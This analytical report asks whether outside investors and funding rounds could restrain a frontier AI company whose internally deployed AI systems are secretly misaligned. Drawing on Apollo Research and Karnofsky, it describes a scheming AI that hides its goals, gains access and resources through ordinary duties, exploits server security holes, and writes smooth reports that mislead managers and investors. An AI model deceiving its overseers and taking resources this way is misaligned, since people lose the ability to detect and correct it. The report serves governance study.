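# Investors and funding as a check on frontier AI companies

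## How frontier AI companies are funded, and the scenario at issue

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek more or less fit this definition. Their models need compute (chips and the data-center capacity to run them), and the companies without a wealthy parent company pay for it by raising money from outside investors in repeated funding rounds. OpenAI collected commitments of $122 billion in March 2026, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received $91.6 billion from its stock-market listing and about $26.0 billion from a concurrent private stock sale. Several of the largest investors are cloud and chip firms that also sell compute to these companies.

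People who supply money on that scale usually get some say in how it is used. Their say would matter most in an emergency where a company's own AI systems had come to run its work toward goals that nobody at the company chose.

### The scenario

In outline it goes like this:

1. A company trains an AI system that can do nearly everything its researchers, programmers and office staff do at a computer.
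2. The company puts a very large number of copies to work. This is internal deployment, the use of AI systems inside the company that built them, for research, coding and operations.
3. The system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. It conceals this.
4. The copies come to choose the research directions, write and check the code, and draft the reports that managers, directors and investors read.

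A company in that condition is a compromised developer, whether or not its managers know. Managers who rely on the AI for information about the company may struggle to find out. The question is then who outside the company could still stop it.

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes, estimates how large such a workforce might be. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, and he discusses the job in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. His argument requires only human-level AI. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the headcount of Google or Intel. Karnofsky took the inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological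 anchors" report, which forecasts the computing that human-level AI would need, and he simplified a good deal. Even if his estimate is ten times too high, the workforce would still be a hundred times the size of Google's.

Karnofsky expects the copies could earn money and spend it on more hardware. He also describes how they might exploit security holes in the company's servers to appear to be doing useful work while using the machines for themselves. In this essay he assumes that the copies share a hostile aim and coordinate on it, and leaves why they might to other essays. This report likewise takes the scenario as given to consider what investors could do, and leaves aside how likely it is.

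*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes how a company might get there. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that build them, and some never to be sold. In the path that worries them, a company unknowingly assigns AI research to a scheming system, one that covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. The system then gains access and resources through its ordinary duties. They also expect companies to hold back more of their best AI from customers for competitive reasons, which would leave outsiders with less to notice.

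Much of this scenario is close to what at least one company says it wants. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through Anthropic's stock-market filing on his blog thezvi, interprets its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. He also reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Leaving most of a company's research to AI workers is therefore a business goal. The scenario adds the misalignment and the failure to notice it.

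### What an investor can do

An investor who wants a company to stop doing something can try to outvote management, enforce a contract, or refuse to provide more money.

Shareholders elect directors, and directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, so the owners of most of an ordinary company's stock can eventually replace the people in charge.

Contract rights are the rights an investor negotiates when it invests. Common ones are information rights, which entitle the investor to specified reports from the company after investing, and vetoes over particular decisions. An investor can also split a promised investment into parts, called tranches, and pay each one only on a set date or when the company meets a set condition.

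Refusing to fund a company requires neither shares in it nor a contract with it. An investor can turn down the next round, or a bank can decline the next loan. Firms that have never dealt with the company can also refuse, and nobody has to give a reason.

Investors' ability to refuse funding matters most at these companies, because founders and foundations hold most of the voting power and contracts cover only what their drafters thought to include.

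### Who holds the votes

Anthropic set out its voting rules in its prospectus, the disclosure document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The company has five classes of stock. The public bought Class A, which carries one vote a share, and Class A holders together have 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1%. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders. They decide by majority, so any four of them can determine how the Class F share votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Anthropic tells Class A buyers that they cannot change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

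The founders also have ordinary shares, which give each of them about 1.6% of the total vote after the listing, based on figures in Financial Express' second *Anthropic IPO* article. Together with the Class F share's 50.1%, seven founders in agreement would control about 61%. New investors cannot reduce that 50.1% by putting in more money, because it stays fixed however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues, as thezvi explains.

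Amazon and Google are the only large shareholders whose stakes Anthropic disclosed. After the listing, Amazon owns 14.7% of the stock and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares were worth about $159 billion at the listing price. Both stakes are entirely Class N stock, which has no vote except where the law requires one. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Class N stock generally converts into voting Class A stock when the holder transfers it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Full conversion would raise its stake to 23.8%, but Amazon chose not to waive a cap on its ownership.

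The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds one Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's board. Ewan Kingston, a business-ethics professor who has tracked the trust's influence, notes that its appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined. The trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive itself. It would have to replace directors, who could then do so. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have a fifth class of stock, Class E, that votes on limited matters. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not much like an AI safety body.

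Most of the people who hold the 50.1% vote work inside the company. They include the chief executive, the president, the chief science officer, the chief compute officer and Christopher Olah, who leads interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model. If the developer were compromised, they might be the first to notice something wrong, or the first the AI tried to fool. The trust is further from daily operations and has real power over the board, but it is not an investor, and it can act only on what somebody tells it.

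Anthropic built the structure to keep investors from pushing it off its mission. It is a public benefit corporation, a form under Delaware law in which directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company's warning that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Shareholders cannot outvote the founders, whether they want the company to go faster or have become frightened and want it to stop. The founders' control will not lapse soon. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the Class F share disappears only once most of the founders have left, and that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which companies once favored as a defense against hostile takeovers.

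OpenAI's structure is different but has a similar result for investors. In an October 2025 restructuring, it moved its business into a public benefit corporation whose directors the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove. By OpenAI's figures at the time, employees and other investors held the stock not owned by the Foundation, which had about 26%, or Microsoft, which had about 27%. Both stakes have probably shrunk, since OpenAI has sold a great deal of new stock. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by late 2025, Verdict reports, but the Foundation chose the board despite owning slightly less stock.

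Shareholders have had similarly little influence at other AI companies. The Straits Times gives the examples of SpaceX and Meta. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands when it listed. Meta for years resisted activist shareholders who raised child-safety questions at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety. The shareholders had identified a real problem, but their votes did not make Meta address it.

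### Contract terms, and the power to refuse

Investors can attach conditions to their funding by contract, as Amazon did with OpenAI. Amazon promised $50 billion in the March round, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching artificial general intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. (The $157 billion in the headline is in Singapore dollars.) Unless one of these happens, Amazon can withhold most of its money without breaking the contract. But neither condition concerns whether the AI does what its developers intend, and the second pays OpenAI for making it more capable. In principle, an investor could make part of its funding depend on safety, but the contract would have to name the danger in advance and include a test that outsiders could check.

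An investor can refuse to put in new money without having to show that anyone breached an obligation. It can act on a rumor or a bad feeling about a meeting, and it can decide at the last moment, using whatever it has learned since the previous funding round.

Refusing to invest, however, hurts a company only if it needs the money. How soon it hurts depends on the company's runway, which is how long it can keep paying its bills without new capital. One investor's refusal does little if another takes its place. Refusal also works only on new stock. When somebody sells Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq, the buyer provides the cash and Anthropic loses none. A falling share price would make Anthropic's next sale of stock more expensive and pay in shares less attractive to its staff, but that is a much weaker pressure than being unable to pay its bills.

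A mild version of investor refusal has already happened. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI sought $30 billion or more and raised about half of that. Investors were worried about their returns, and a Bloomberg report, carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, links the change of mood to the cost of AI infrastructure and possible obstacles to new data centers.

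### Who funds whom

The headline figures for these companies are easy to misread. A "post-money" valuation includes the money just raised. OpenAI's investors valued it at $730 billion before the March round, and the $122 billion raised brought that to the $852 billion that the press reported. A "fully diluted" valuation counts shares that employees and others may receive later. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives a fully diluted valuation of $1.5 trillion and a valuation of $1.1 trillion without those shares, both at $83 a share. The $81 billion grew to $93.5 billion when the banks running the sale used an option to buy more stock, and about $1.9 billion of the larger sum went to existing shareholders who sold stock.

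Revenue figures need similar care because some are run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a year. OpenAI was taking in about $2 billion a month in March 2026, a run rate of $24 billion, but it booked $13.1 billion in revenue in all of 2025.

Many of the deals also tie investment to purchases of compute. In a compute-for-equity deal, a cloud or chip firm takes a stake in an AI company that agrees to buy compute from it. For example, when Amazon invested in OpenAI, OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of capacity running on Amazon's Trainium chips. A compute commitment is a contract to pay for a stated amount of compute over several years, often whether or not the company uses it. Anthropic's commitments total nearly $900 billion.

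Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, including a $65 billion round in May that valued it at $965 billion. The November sales brought in another $117.6 billion before fees. Besides Amazon and Google, Anthropic has many financial investors. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* lists reported investments of $6 billion by ICONIQ Capital, $4.75 billion by Coatue Management, $4.5 billion by Singapore's GIC and $3 billion by Sequoia Capital.

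xAI raised $20 billion in a private round early in 2026, of which $3 billion came from the Saudi company Humain, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). After xAI's merger with SpaceX, Humain's stake was due to turn into SpaceX stock. SpaceX then listed in June, in what was the largest stock-market debut on record until Anthropic's, as Khaleej Times reports. For OpenAI's November round the latest total comes from CNBC's sources, by way of Interfax's *CNBC сообщил об инвестраунде OpenAI на $15 млрд*.

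The table gives the position as of December 2026.

| Company | Main outside funders | Latest round or listing | Amount | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank, Microsoft; Coatue and T. Rowe Price among those in the November round | Private round, November 2026 | $15bn (March 2026: $122bn) | $1.25tn | Interfax; Verdict; Hindustan Times |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, public shareholders; also Nvidia, Microsoft, ICONIQ, Coatue, GIC | Nasdaq listing and private placement, November 2026 | $119.5bn, of which $117.6bn went to the company | $1.5tn fully diluted, $1.1tn undiluted | Anthropic; Khaleej Times |
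| xAI (inside SpaceX) | SpaceX's public shareholders; Humain | SpaceX listing, June 2026 | Record debut until Anthropic's (xAI's own round, early 2026: $20bn) | – | Khaleej Times; Nairametrics |
| DeepSeek | Investors in a pending round | Private round, near completion in October 2026 | About $12bn | – | Nairametrics |
| Google | None needed for a round; its parent Alphabet pays | No separate round | – | $3.49tn for Alphabet, 16 November 2026 | Asianet Newsable |
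| Meta | None needed for a round; Meta's own business pays | No separate round | – | Publicly traded | – |

Google and Meta differ from the rest because advertising profits pay for much of their AI work, so there is no funding round for investors to refuse. They are not fully independent of outside money, since big cloud companies have raised hundreds of billions of dollars for their spending plans, as Khaleej Times notes. But a bank that lends to Alphabet is judging its search advertising business, and it could expect repayment even if it had grave doubts about Google's AI research. If the compromised developer were Google or Meta, investors' refusal to fund it would have little effect.

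OpenAI is the clearest case of a company that depends on outside capital, because it still loses money on its operations. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which funded it for years, but its turn to outside investors brings it closer to OpenAI's position. xAI falls somewhere between self-funding and dependence on investors. It can draw on SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses, but SpaceX itself turned to public investors in June 2026. Anthropic is the hardest to place. It grew on outside capital, yet it came close to breaking even on operations in mid-2026 and then sold more stock than any company had ever sold in a market debut. Withholding new capital would not constrain a self-financing company at all, meaning one that can pay for its operations and growth from its own earnings.

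There are also fewer investors who could refuse than the number of rounds suggests. Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Coatue and Sequoia have all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google owns a seventh of Anthropic, sells it computing and competes with it. If a handful of these firms refused to invest at the same time, the effect on either company could be large. But by refusing, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia would also put one of their own biggest customers at risk.

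## The case that needing investors restrains a company

A company that raises money every year has to satisfy the people who supply it. If they came to believe that its AI systems were running the company for purposes of their own, they would have good reason to stop paying, and without their money the company would eventually run out of compute. For this to work as a check on a compromised developer, four conditions must all hold:

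1. Need. The company needs new outside money.
2. Knowledge. Investors can tell that something is wrong.
3. Willingness. They would refuse to invest, and so would anyone who might take their place.
4. Timing. The refusal stops the company before its AI systems can do without investors.

The check can be no stronger than the weakest of these four conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that need has a 90% chance of holding, willingness 80%, timing 70% and knowledge 10%. Investors then have at most a 10% chance of stopping the company, whatever the other three figures are. If the four conditions are independent, the chance is the product of the four figures, about 5%. Making investors certain to refuse would raise that only to about 6%, while doubling their chance of noticing the problem would raise it to about 10%.

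Investors have their own money at stake, so they have a reason to look closely at a company, and they decide again in every funding round whether to invest. The prospect of refusal may be enough to restrain managers, because those who expect to ask for money again next year have a reason to behave well in the meantime. A misaligned AI that had taken over the managers' work would have to hide its misalignment through one round after another. Economists worked out most of this reasoning decades ago, with start-ups and oil companies in mind.

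### Paying in stages

Venture capitalists, who fund young and risky companies, often pay in stages. This lets them abandon a project that isn't working, which can turn a bad investment into a good one. Suppose a project needs $100 million and has an even chance of returning $180 million or nothing. An investor who pays everything at the start gets back $90 million on average, a loss of $10 million. Now suppose the first $20 million is enough to find out whether the project works, and the investor adds the other $80 million only if it does. The investor then loses $20 million half the time and gains $80 million the other half, for an average gain of $30 million.

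*The Structure and Governance of Venture-Capital Organizations* (Sahlman, 1990) describes the stock-purchase agreements that govern venture-capital investments. These agreements cover the amount and timing of the money, the investor's information rights, and the structure of the board. The investor can therefore negotiate the payment schedule and its access to information together.

In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors monitored more often in industries with few tangible assets, heavy research spending and high market values relative to the accounting value of their assets. Investors also concentrated their money in early-stage and high-technology companies, where insiders know far more than outsiders. Frontier AI companies resemble these firms in their research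 spending and valuations. They also return to investors often. OpenAI and Anthropic each raised money at least twice in 2026.

Investors who check on a company often may still miss problems, though. The option in the example is valuable only because spending the first $20 million shows whether the project has failed. If a failed project looks like a success at that point, the investor pays the remaining $80 million and loses it all. A compromised developer could look like a success in the same way, with popular products and rising revenue.

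Refusing further funding can also hurt healthy companies. *Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation* (Parry, 2025) models the US venture capital market, with investors staging their payments to limit losses from failures that entrepreneurs hide. In the model, start-ups that rely on follow-on funding risk closing prematurely. This supports the view that refusal is powerful, but an investor who refused on every vague suspicion would destroy some good companies and lose the money it had already invested in them.

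### Companies that can pay for themselves

The option to abandon a company gives an investor no hold over it once it stops asking for money. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, builds a theory of corporate finance around this problem. He defines free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Managers who fund projects internally avoid the scrutiny of raising capital and the risk that investors will refuse or demand a high price. They also tend to want growth, which brings them power and higher pay. A company with plenty of free cash flow can therefore keep expanding after outsiders would have stopped funding it.

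Jensen's main example is the oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s. In 1984, the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28% of the total for the top 200 firms in a business magazine's survey. He argues that the industry needed to shrink. But managers did not have to ask anyone for money, so they were able to keep spending on exploration that earned less than the cost of capital and to buy businesses they knew little about, including a retailer and a maker of office equipment. Estimates he cites put the value of the oil and gas from this exploration at anywhere from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent.

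By contrast, Jensen writes, fast-growing companies with good projects but no free cash flow must go to the capital markets regularly, and each time investors can evaluate the company, its management and its plans. The price investors pay shows their judgment.

OpenAI fits this description, and investors' judgment of it in its November 2026 funding round was mixed. They supplied about half of what OpenAI had sought, at a valuation below the roughly $1.4 trillion it had wanted. Yet Nairametrics calculated that the valuation was still about 46.7% higher than in March. None of the investors' reported worries concerned OpenAI's control over its AI systems.

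One very large sale of stock can also free a company from investors for a while. In *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, Bolton (2014) describes a model he developed with Hui Chen and Neng Wang in which a firm's conduct depends on its ratio of cash to capital. A firm with a very high ratio behaves as if it had no financial constraint, while one with a low ratio invests too little, may sell assets cheaply and raises outside money only as a last resort. Anthropic's November stock sales moved it closer to the high end, so investors have less power over it now than a year ago, at least until it spends the cash.

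Jensen's remedy for free cash flow was debt. A company that owes fixed payments has less cash for managers to spend as they please, and its creditors can take it to bankruptcy court if it doesn't pay. Compute commitments have some of the same effect. Anthropic has to keep paying for compute even if its revenue stops growing, which could send it back to investors sooner than we would expect from its current earnings. But in Jensen's theory, debt payments take money away from managers' favorite projects, whereas these payments buy what a misaligned AI would probably most want the company to have.

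### The threat to end funding

Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, analyze investors who commit in advance to end funding if a company performs poorly. Patrick Bolton explains in a later essay that they had in mind a company whose earnings are private information, so its managers can understate them and keep the difference. The company has a reason to repay each loan because doing so gives it access to the next one.

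Suppose a project runs for two years and costs $10 million a year. Each year it brings in either $8 million or $28 million, with equal probability, and only the managers see which. They have no money of their own and spend whatever they keep. Everyone knows the project always brings in at least $8 million a year, so the investor can insist on getting that much.

If the project lasted only one year, managers who earned $28 million would report $8 million and keep $20 million. An investor would never put in the $10 million because it would always get back only $8 million, even though the project earns $18 million on average.

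With two years, the investor can offer a deal. If the managers pay $17 million after the first year, it will fund the second. If they pay only $8 million, it stops. After a good first year, the managers compare two choices:

- They can pay the $17 million and keep $11 million. In the second year, which is the last, they will pay $8 million whatever happens and keep either nothing or $20 million. That is worth $10 million on average, so honesty brings them $21 million.
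- They can claim a bad year, pay $8 million and keep $20 million. There is no second year, so lying brings them $20 million.

The managers do slightly better by telling the truth. After a bad first year they cannot pay $17 million, and the funding ends. The investor gains $5 million if the first year is good and loses $2 million if it is bad, for an average gain of $1.5 million. Because the investor can credibly threaten to stop funding, a project that nobody would have funded for only one year goes ahead.

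A small change to the example undoes this result. Suppose the managers can save the money they hide. They lie about a good first year, keep $20 million, and use $10 million of it to fund the second year themselves. They then collect all of that year's earnings, which average $18 million, and finish with $28 million. Honesty would get them only $21 million, so the threat no longer deters them from lying. This is Jensen's point about internal funds, and it is why the argument applies only to a company that needs investors' money.

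The result also fails if a second investor will fund the second year after the first leaves. The managers can then keep the $20 million and still expect another $10 million. Bolton's essay discusses the similar problem of non-exclusivity in loans, where a borrower can often turn to new lenders without asking the old ones. Most promises in a loan contract bind only the borrower, so the old lender cannot enforce them against the new one. An investor who gave up on a frontier AI company likewise could not stop others from funding it.

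In the second year, the managers pay the minimum because they have no further funding to lose. A misaligned AI that expected to stop needing investors soon would be in the same position, so the threat of losing a later funding round would give it no reason to behave well in the current one. This threat would therefore restrain the AI least when it was closest to independence.

In the example, the investor would also willingly carry out its threat to stop funding, because the second year costs $10 million and returns $8 million. The contract therefore has to include its promise to continue. Frontier AI investors are often in the opposite position. If they expect to profit from the next round, refusing to fund it would cost them money, so the company may doubt that they would refuse.

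A harder problem for the argument is that the investor in Bolton and Scharfstein's model reacts to poor financial performance. The investor can detect this without seeing the company's books, because a firm that has only $8 million cannot pay $17 million. But a compromised developer that was profitable could make every payment on time, and the investor could not tell from the payments what the developer's AI systems were trying to do.

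Bolton and Scharfstein are mainly interested in how the threat affects rivals. Rivals who know that investors will leave after a bad year have a reason to cause one. In the example, a rival could get rid of a competitor by cutting prices enough to turn the good year into a bad one. The best contract therefore weakens the threat somewhat, even though this also weakens discipline. If a contract ended an AI company's funding at the first sign of misalignment, a competitor could try similar sabotage, such as spreading false alarms. Investors would have reason to demand strong evidence before acting, but gathering it may take too long.

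### Who would choose to stop

Investors may be better placed than managers to end a project because they have no personal attachment to it. In an example from Hart's *Financial Contracting* (2001), an entrepreneur gets personal satisfaction worth $100 from continuing a project, while ending it now would save $200. The entrepreneur owns 10% of the project, so would gain only $20 by stopping but lose the $100 of satisfaction, and therefore continues. The investor cares only about the money and would stop, which is the better outcome for the two of them together.

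If stopping would save only $80, the investor would still stop. This time that would be a mistake, because the entrepreneur's satisfaction is worth more than the money saved. A good contract therefore gives control to the investor in some circumstances and to the entrepreneur in others.

The founders of an AI company may resemble Hart's entrepreneur, too committed to their work to stop when they should, which would be a reason to give investors a say. But Hart's calculation includes only the entrepreneur and the investor. If continuing made the investor $80 richer and cost everybody else $1,000, both would choose to continue.

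Hart also summarizes a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies. The venture capitalists obtained full control when a company did badly, but kept their financial claims and gave up most of their control when it did very well. They also had less control in late rounds. Hart explains that a company close to completing its project needs less money relative to its future profits, so it has less need to give up control. If this pattern holds, investors' contractual powers would be weakest in a mature, commercially successful company, and a compromised developer could easily fit that description.

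The same study gives some reason to think that safety conditions could work in investment contracts. Future funding, ownership and control often depended on specific measures of performance, some of which were not financial. For instance, an entrepreneur might receive a larger share of the returns if the US Food and Drug Administration approved the company's product. The agency assesses whether a drug is safe and effective, so investors already tie rewards to safety decisions when a credible outsider makes them. A safety condition in an AI company's contract would need a similar outside judge.

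### Due diligence as a form of governance

In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) propose four market mechanisms for governing AI: insurance, auditing, procurement standards and due diligence (the checks an investor makes on a company before putting money in). They argue that a company with fewer risks can attract capital on better terms, which gives its competitors a reason to copy its safer practices. They do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

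According to the paper, due diligence matters because it informs where capital goes. The paper describes several kinds, covering a company's finances, legal position, operations, technology and market. Operational due diligence includes the company's risk management and cybersecurity, and technical due diligence requires specialists who can assess its AI models. A thorough investor would therefore look at some of the places where signs of a misaligned system might appear. But due diligence has a commercial purpose, and the paper quotes a description of its goal as making the buyer "comfortable enough to go through with the deal".

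To describe how investors weigh an opportunity, Moreira Tomei and colleagues use a formula for risk-adjusted value:

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

E(X) is the expected return, averaged over the possible outcomes. σ(X) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the outcomes vary. λ is the investor's risk aversion, or how much expected return the investor would give up to avoid that variation.

Suppose an investment has an even chance of gaining $60 billion or losing $20 billion, so its expected return is $20 billion and its standard deviation is $40 billion. Two investors with the same facts about the company can decide differently because they weigh risk differently. An investor with a λ of 0.6 subtracts $24 billion for risk, which leaves minus $4 billion, and refuses. An investor with a λ of 0.2 subtracts $8 billion, which leaves $12 billion, and invests.

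The paper acknowledges that during periods of AI hype, investors' risk aversion (λ) is low and they accept more volatile investments. Biases can also make them underestimate their own risk aversion or the range of possible outcomes. Needing investors would therefore restrain companies least when money is easiest to raise, which is also when companies can expand fastest.

Secrecy can push investors either way. Moreira Tomei and colleagues let λ depend on how much more the company knows than the investor does:

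λ(I) = λ₀ × e^(s × I)

Here I is the information gap, λ₀ is the investor's risk aversion when there is no gap, and s is how strongly the investor reacts to one. In the example above, a λ₀ of 0.4 gives a risk-adjusted value of $4 billion with full information. If the gap is 1 and s is 0.5, the investor becomes more cautious and the value falls to about minus $6.4 billion. If s is −0.5 instead, the investor becomes bolder and the value rises to about $10.3 billion. The paper plots both cases without estimating which is more common. The case for investor restraint depends on investors being the cautious kind, who withhold money when a company doesn't disclose information.

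The formula also leaves out most of what makes the scenario alarming. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that E(X) covers the investor's private returns, and includes harm to others only if somebody deliberately adds it. They also say the formula may miss regulatory and ethical risks, including unintended harm from AI. If the investment above also carried a chance of a disaster costing outsiders $1 trillion, its risk-adjusted value would stay the same unless the investor expected to pay part of that cost. A compromised developer might even score better than an honest one, because an AI that writes smooth progress reports would make the returns look steadier and reduce σ(X).

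The paper's historical example is BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, which spilled about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. BP paid $65 billion in cleanup costs and settlements, and its market value fell by $105 billion, or 55%. Moreira Tomei and colleagues credit investors with forcing the company to disclose its liabilities and with improving its governance and safety. This is evidence that investors can change how a large company behaves, but they did so after the accident, when the damage was visible from the air and they had already lost a great deal of money. A check on a compromised developer would have to work before anything so obvious happened.

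One proposal for helping investors act earlier is that AI companies publish standardized information, including quarterly reports of how much they spent on compute for the stages of training, for safety work and for running finished models. These figures could be useful because a misaligned AI with plans of its own would probably need compute to carry them out. But the figures would come from the company's own systems, so investors would need an independent way to check them.

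### The conditions attached to OpenAI's money

Two large investments in OpenAI came with conditions about what the company would do. In the first, in the spring of 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, $10 billion of which it planned to pass on to other investors. It would pay $10 billion at first and the rest by the end of the year, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not completed its corporate restructuring by December 31, 2025.

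OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, and SoftBank paid the rest in December. SoftBank committed another $30 billion in February 2026, Nairametrics reports. SoftBank got the restructuring it wanted, but its condition had less influence than this suggests, because OpenAI had already published its plan to restructure in December 2024, before SoftBank set its terms. Those terms added a deadline and a penalty of up to $20 billion for missing it.

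OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control over the business, but it dropped that idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. SoftBank's money helped bring about a new corporate structure, while the attorneys general influenced who would control it.

Amazon's condition, that OpenAI list its shares or reach artificial general intelligence, has had less effect so far. OpenAI has since delayed its listing and sold more stock privately, so the prospect of $35 billion was evidently not enough to keep it to its earlier schedule. Perhaps OpenAI expects to collect the money later, in which case it loses little by waiting.

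These deals are good evidence that investors can make tens of billions of dollars conditional on a company's conduct, and that a company will accept such terms when it needs the money. This supports the argument about need and partly supports the one about willingness. The deals are much weaker evidence about safety, because lawyers can quickly verify public events such as a completed restructuring or a stock-market listing, but no filing shows whether an AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals.

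Both investors also used their influence to make OpenAI easier to invest in. The restructuring gave investors ordinary stock in place of stakes with capped profits, and a listing would open the company to public shareholders, as it did for Anthropic. A company that meets conditions like these can raise money from more investors, so each investor's refusal matters less.

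## The case that investors push a company forward

SoftBank's and Amazon's conditions rewarded OpenAI for becoming easier to invest in or for building more capable AI. We would expect such conditions if investors mainly push AI companies forward. An investor buys a share of a company's future profits, and a frontier AI company earns more by training better models sooner and selling them to more customers. Investors' money also pays for faster development. OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft that "if there is no funding, there is no big computer," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

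On this view, investors would be little help against a compromised developer and might make it more dangerous, because its faster research and rising revenue would attract more money. If a director wanted to slow down and investigate something odd, investors might be among those pressing the company to continue.

### What an investor stands to gain and lose

Suppose an investor can put $5 billion into a frontier AI company. There is a 90% chance that things go well, in which case the investor gains $10 billion and the company's products make everyone else $1 trillion better off. There is a 10% chance that the company's AI causes a catastrophe that costs everyone else $20 trillion. The investor then loses only its $5 billion, because shareholders can't lose more than they paid for their shares.

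| Outcome | Investor | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Things go well (90%) | +$10 billion | +$1 trillion |
| Catastrophe (10%) | −$5 billion | −$20 trillion |
| Average | +$8.5 billion | −$1.1 trillion |

The investor makes money on average unless the chance of catastrophe is above two-thirds, but everyone else would want the project to stop if the chance were above about 5%. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and here it is so large that giving investors better information barely helps. An investor who learned that the true risk was 30% would still expect to gain $5.5 billion, so investors could know everything about a compromised developer and still be willing to fund it.

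Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026). He points out that the prospectus describes how AI could harm the company's shareholders but not how it could harm everyone else. He adds that some of the wider harm could eventually reach shareholders too.

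Lawsuits are one way the harm a company causes could cost its investors money. Fear of them gives investors a reason to care about any harm the company can afford to pay for, but much less reason to care about a catastrophe. The November listing valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so even giving the victims the whole company would cover only 7.5% of the $20 trillion loss in the example. Insurance may not cover the rest, since Anthropic warns that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover such an event, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

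An investor who cares about the rest of the world also has to consider that someone else may supply the money. If there is a 95% chance of this, refusing lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 10% to 9.5%. That reduction is still worth $55 billion on average to everyone else, but the investor gives up $8.5 billion to provide it and gets almost nothing back. Even if every investor abandoned the company, they might fund a rival taking similar risks.

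One possible remedy is to limit what investors can gain. OpenAI tried this in 2019, when it set up a "capped-profit" company to raise money from Microsoft and others. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed court exhibits from Musk's lawsuit that include an email from Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood. She noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". OpenAI's 2025 restructuring removed the cap on Microsoft's returns, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports. In the example, a cap of $10 billion would change nothing, while one low enough to make the investor cautious might also have made it unwilling to invest.

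### Investors who own a little of everything

Pension funds and index funds spread their money across thousands of companies. A catastrophe that damaged the whole economy would reduce the value of nearly everything they own, so they have a financial reason to care about harm that one company does to the others.

In the example, if refusing were certain to stop the project, an investor would gain financially by refusing once the catastrophe threatened more than $85 billion of its other assets. If another investor would step in 95% of the time, that threshold rises to $1.7 trillion. Only a few institutions are that large. One is BlackRock, which manages well over $10 trillion, but most of that money belongs to its clients, and BlackRock earns fees for managing it. BlackRock was in talks to join OpenAI's latest funding round, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks With UAE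 Funds For $30B Funding*.

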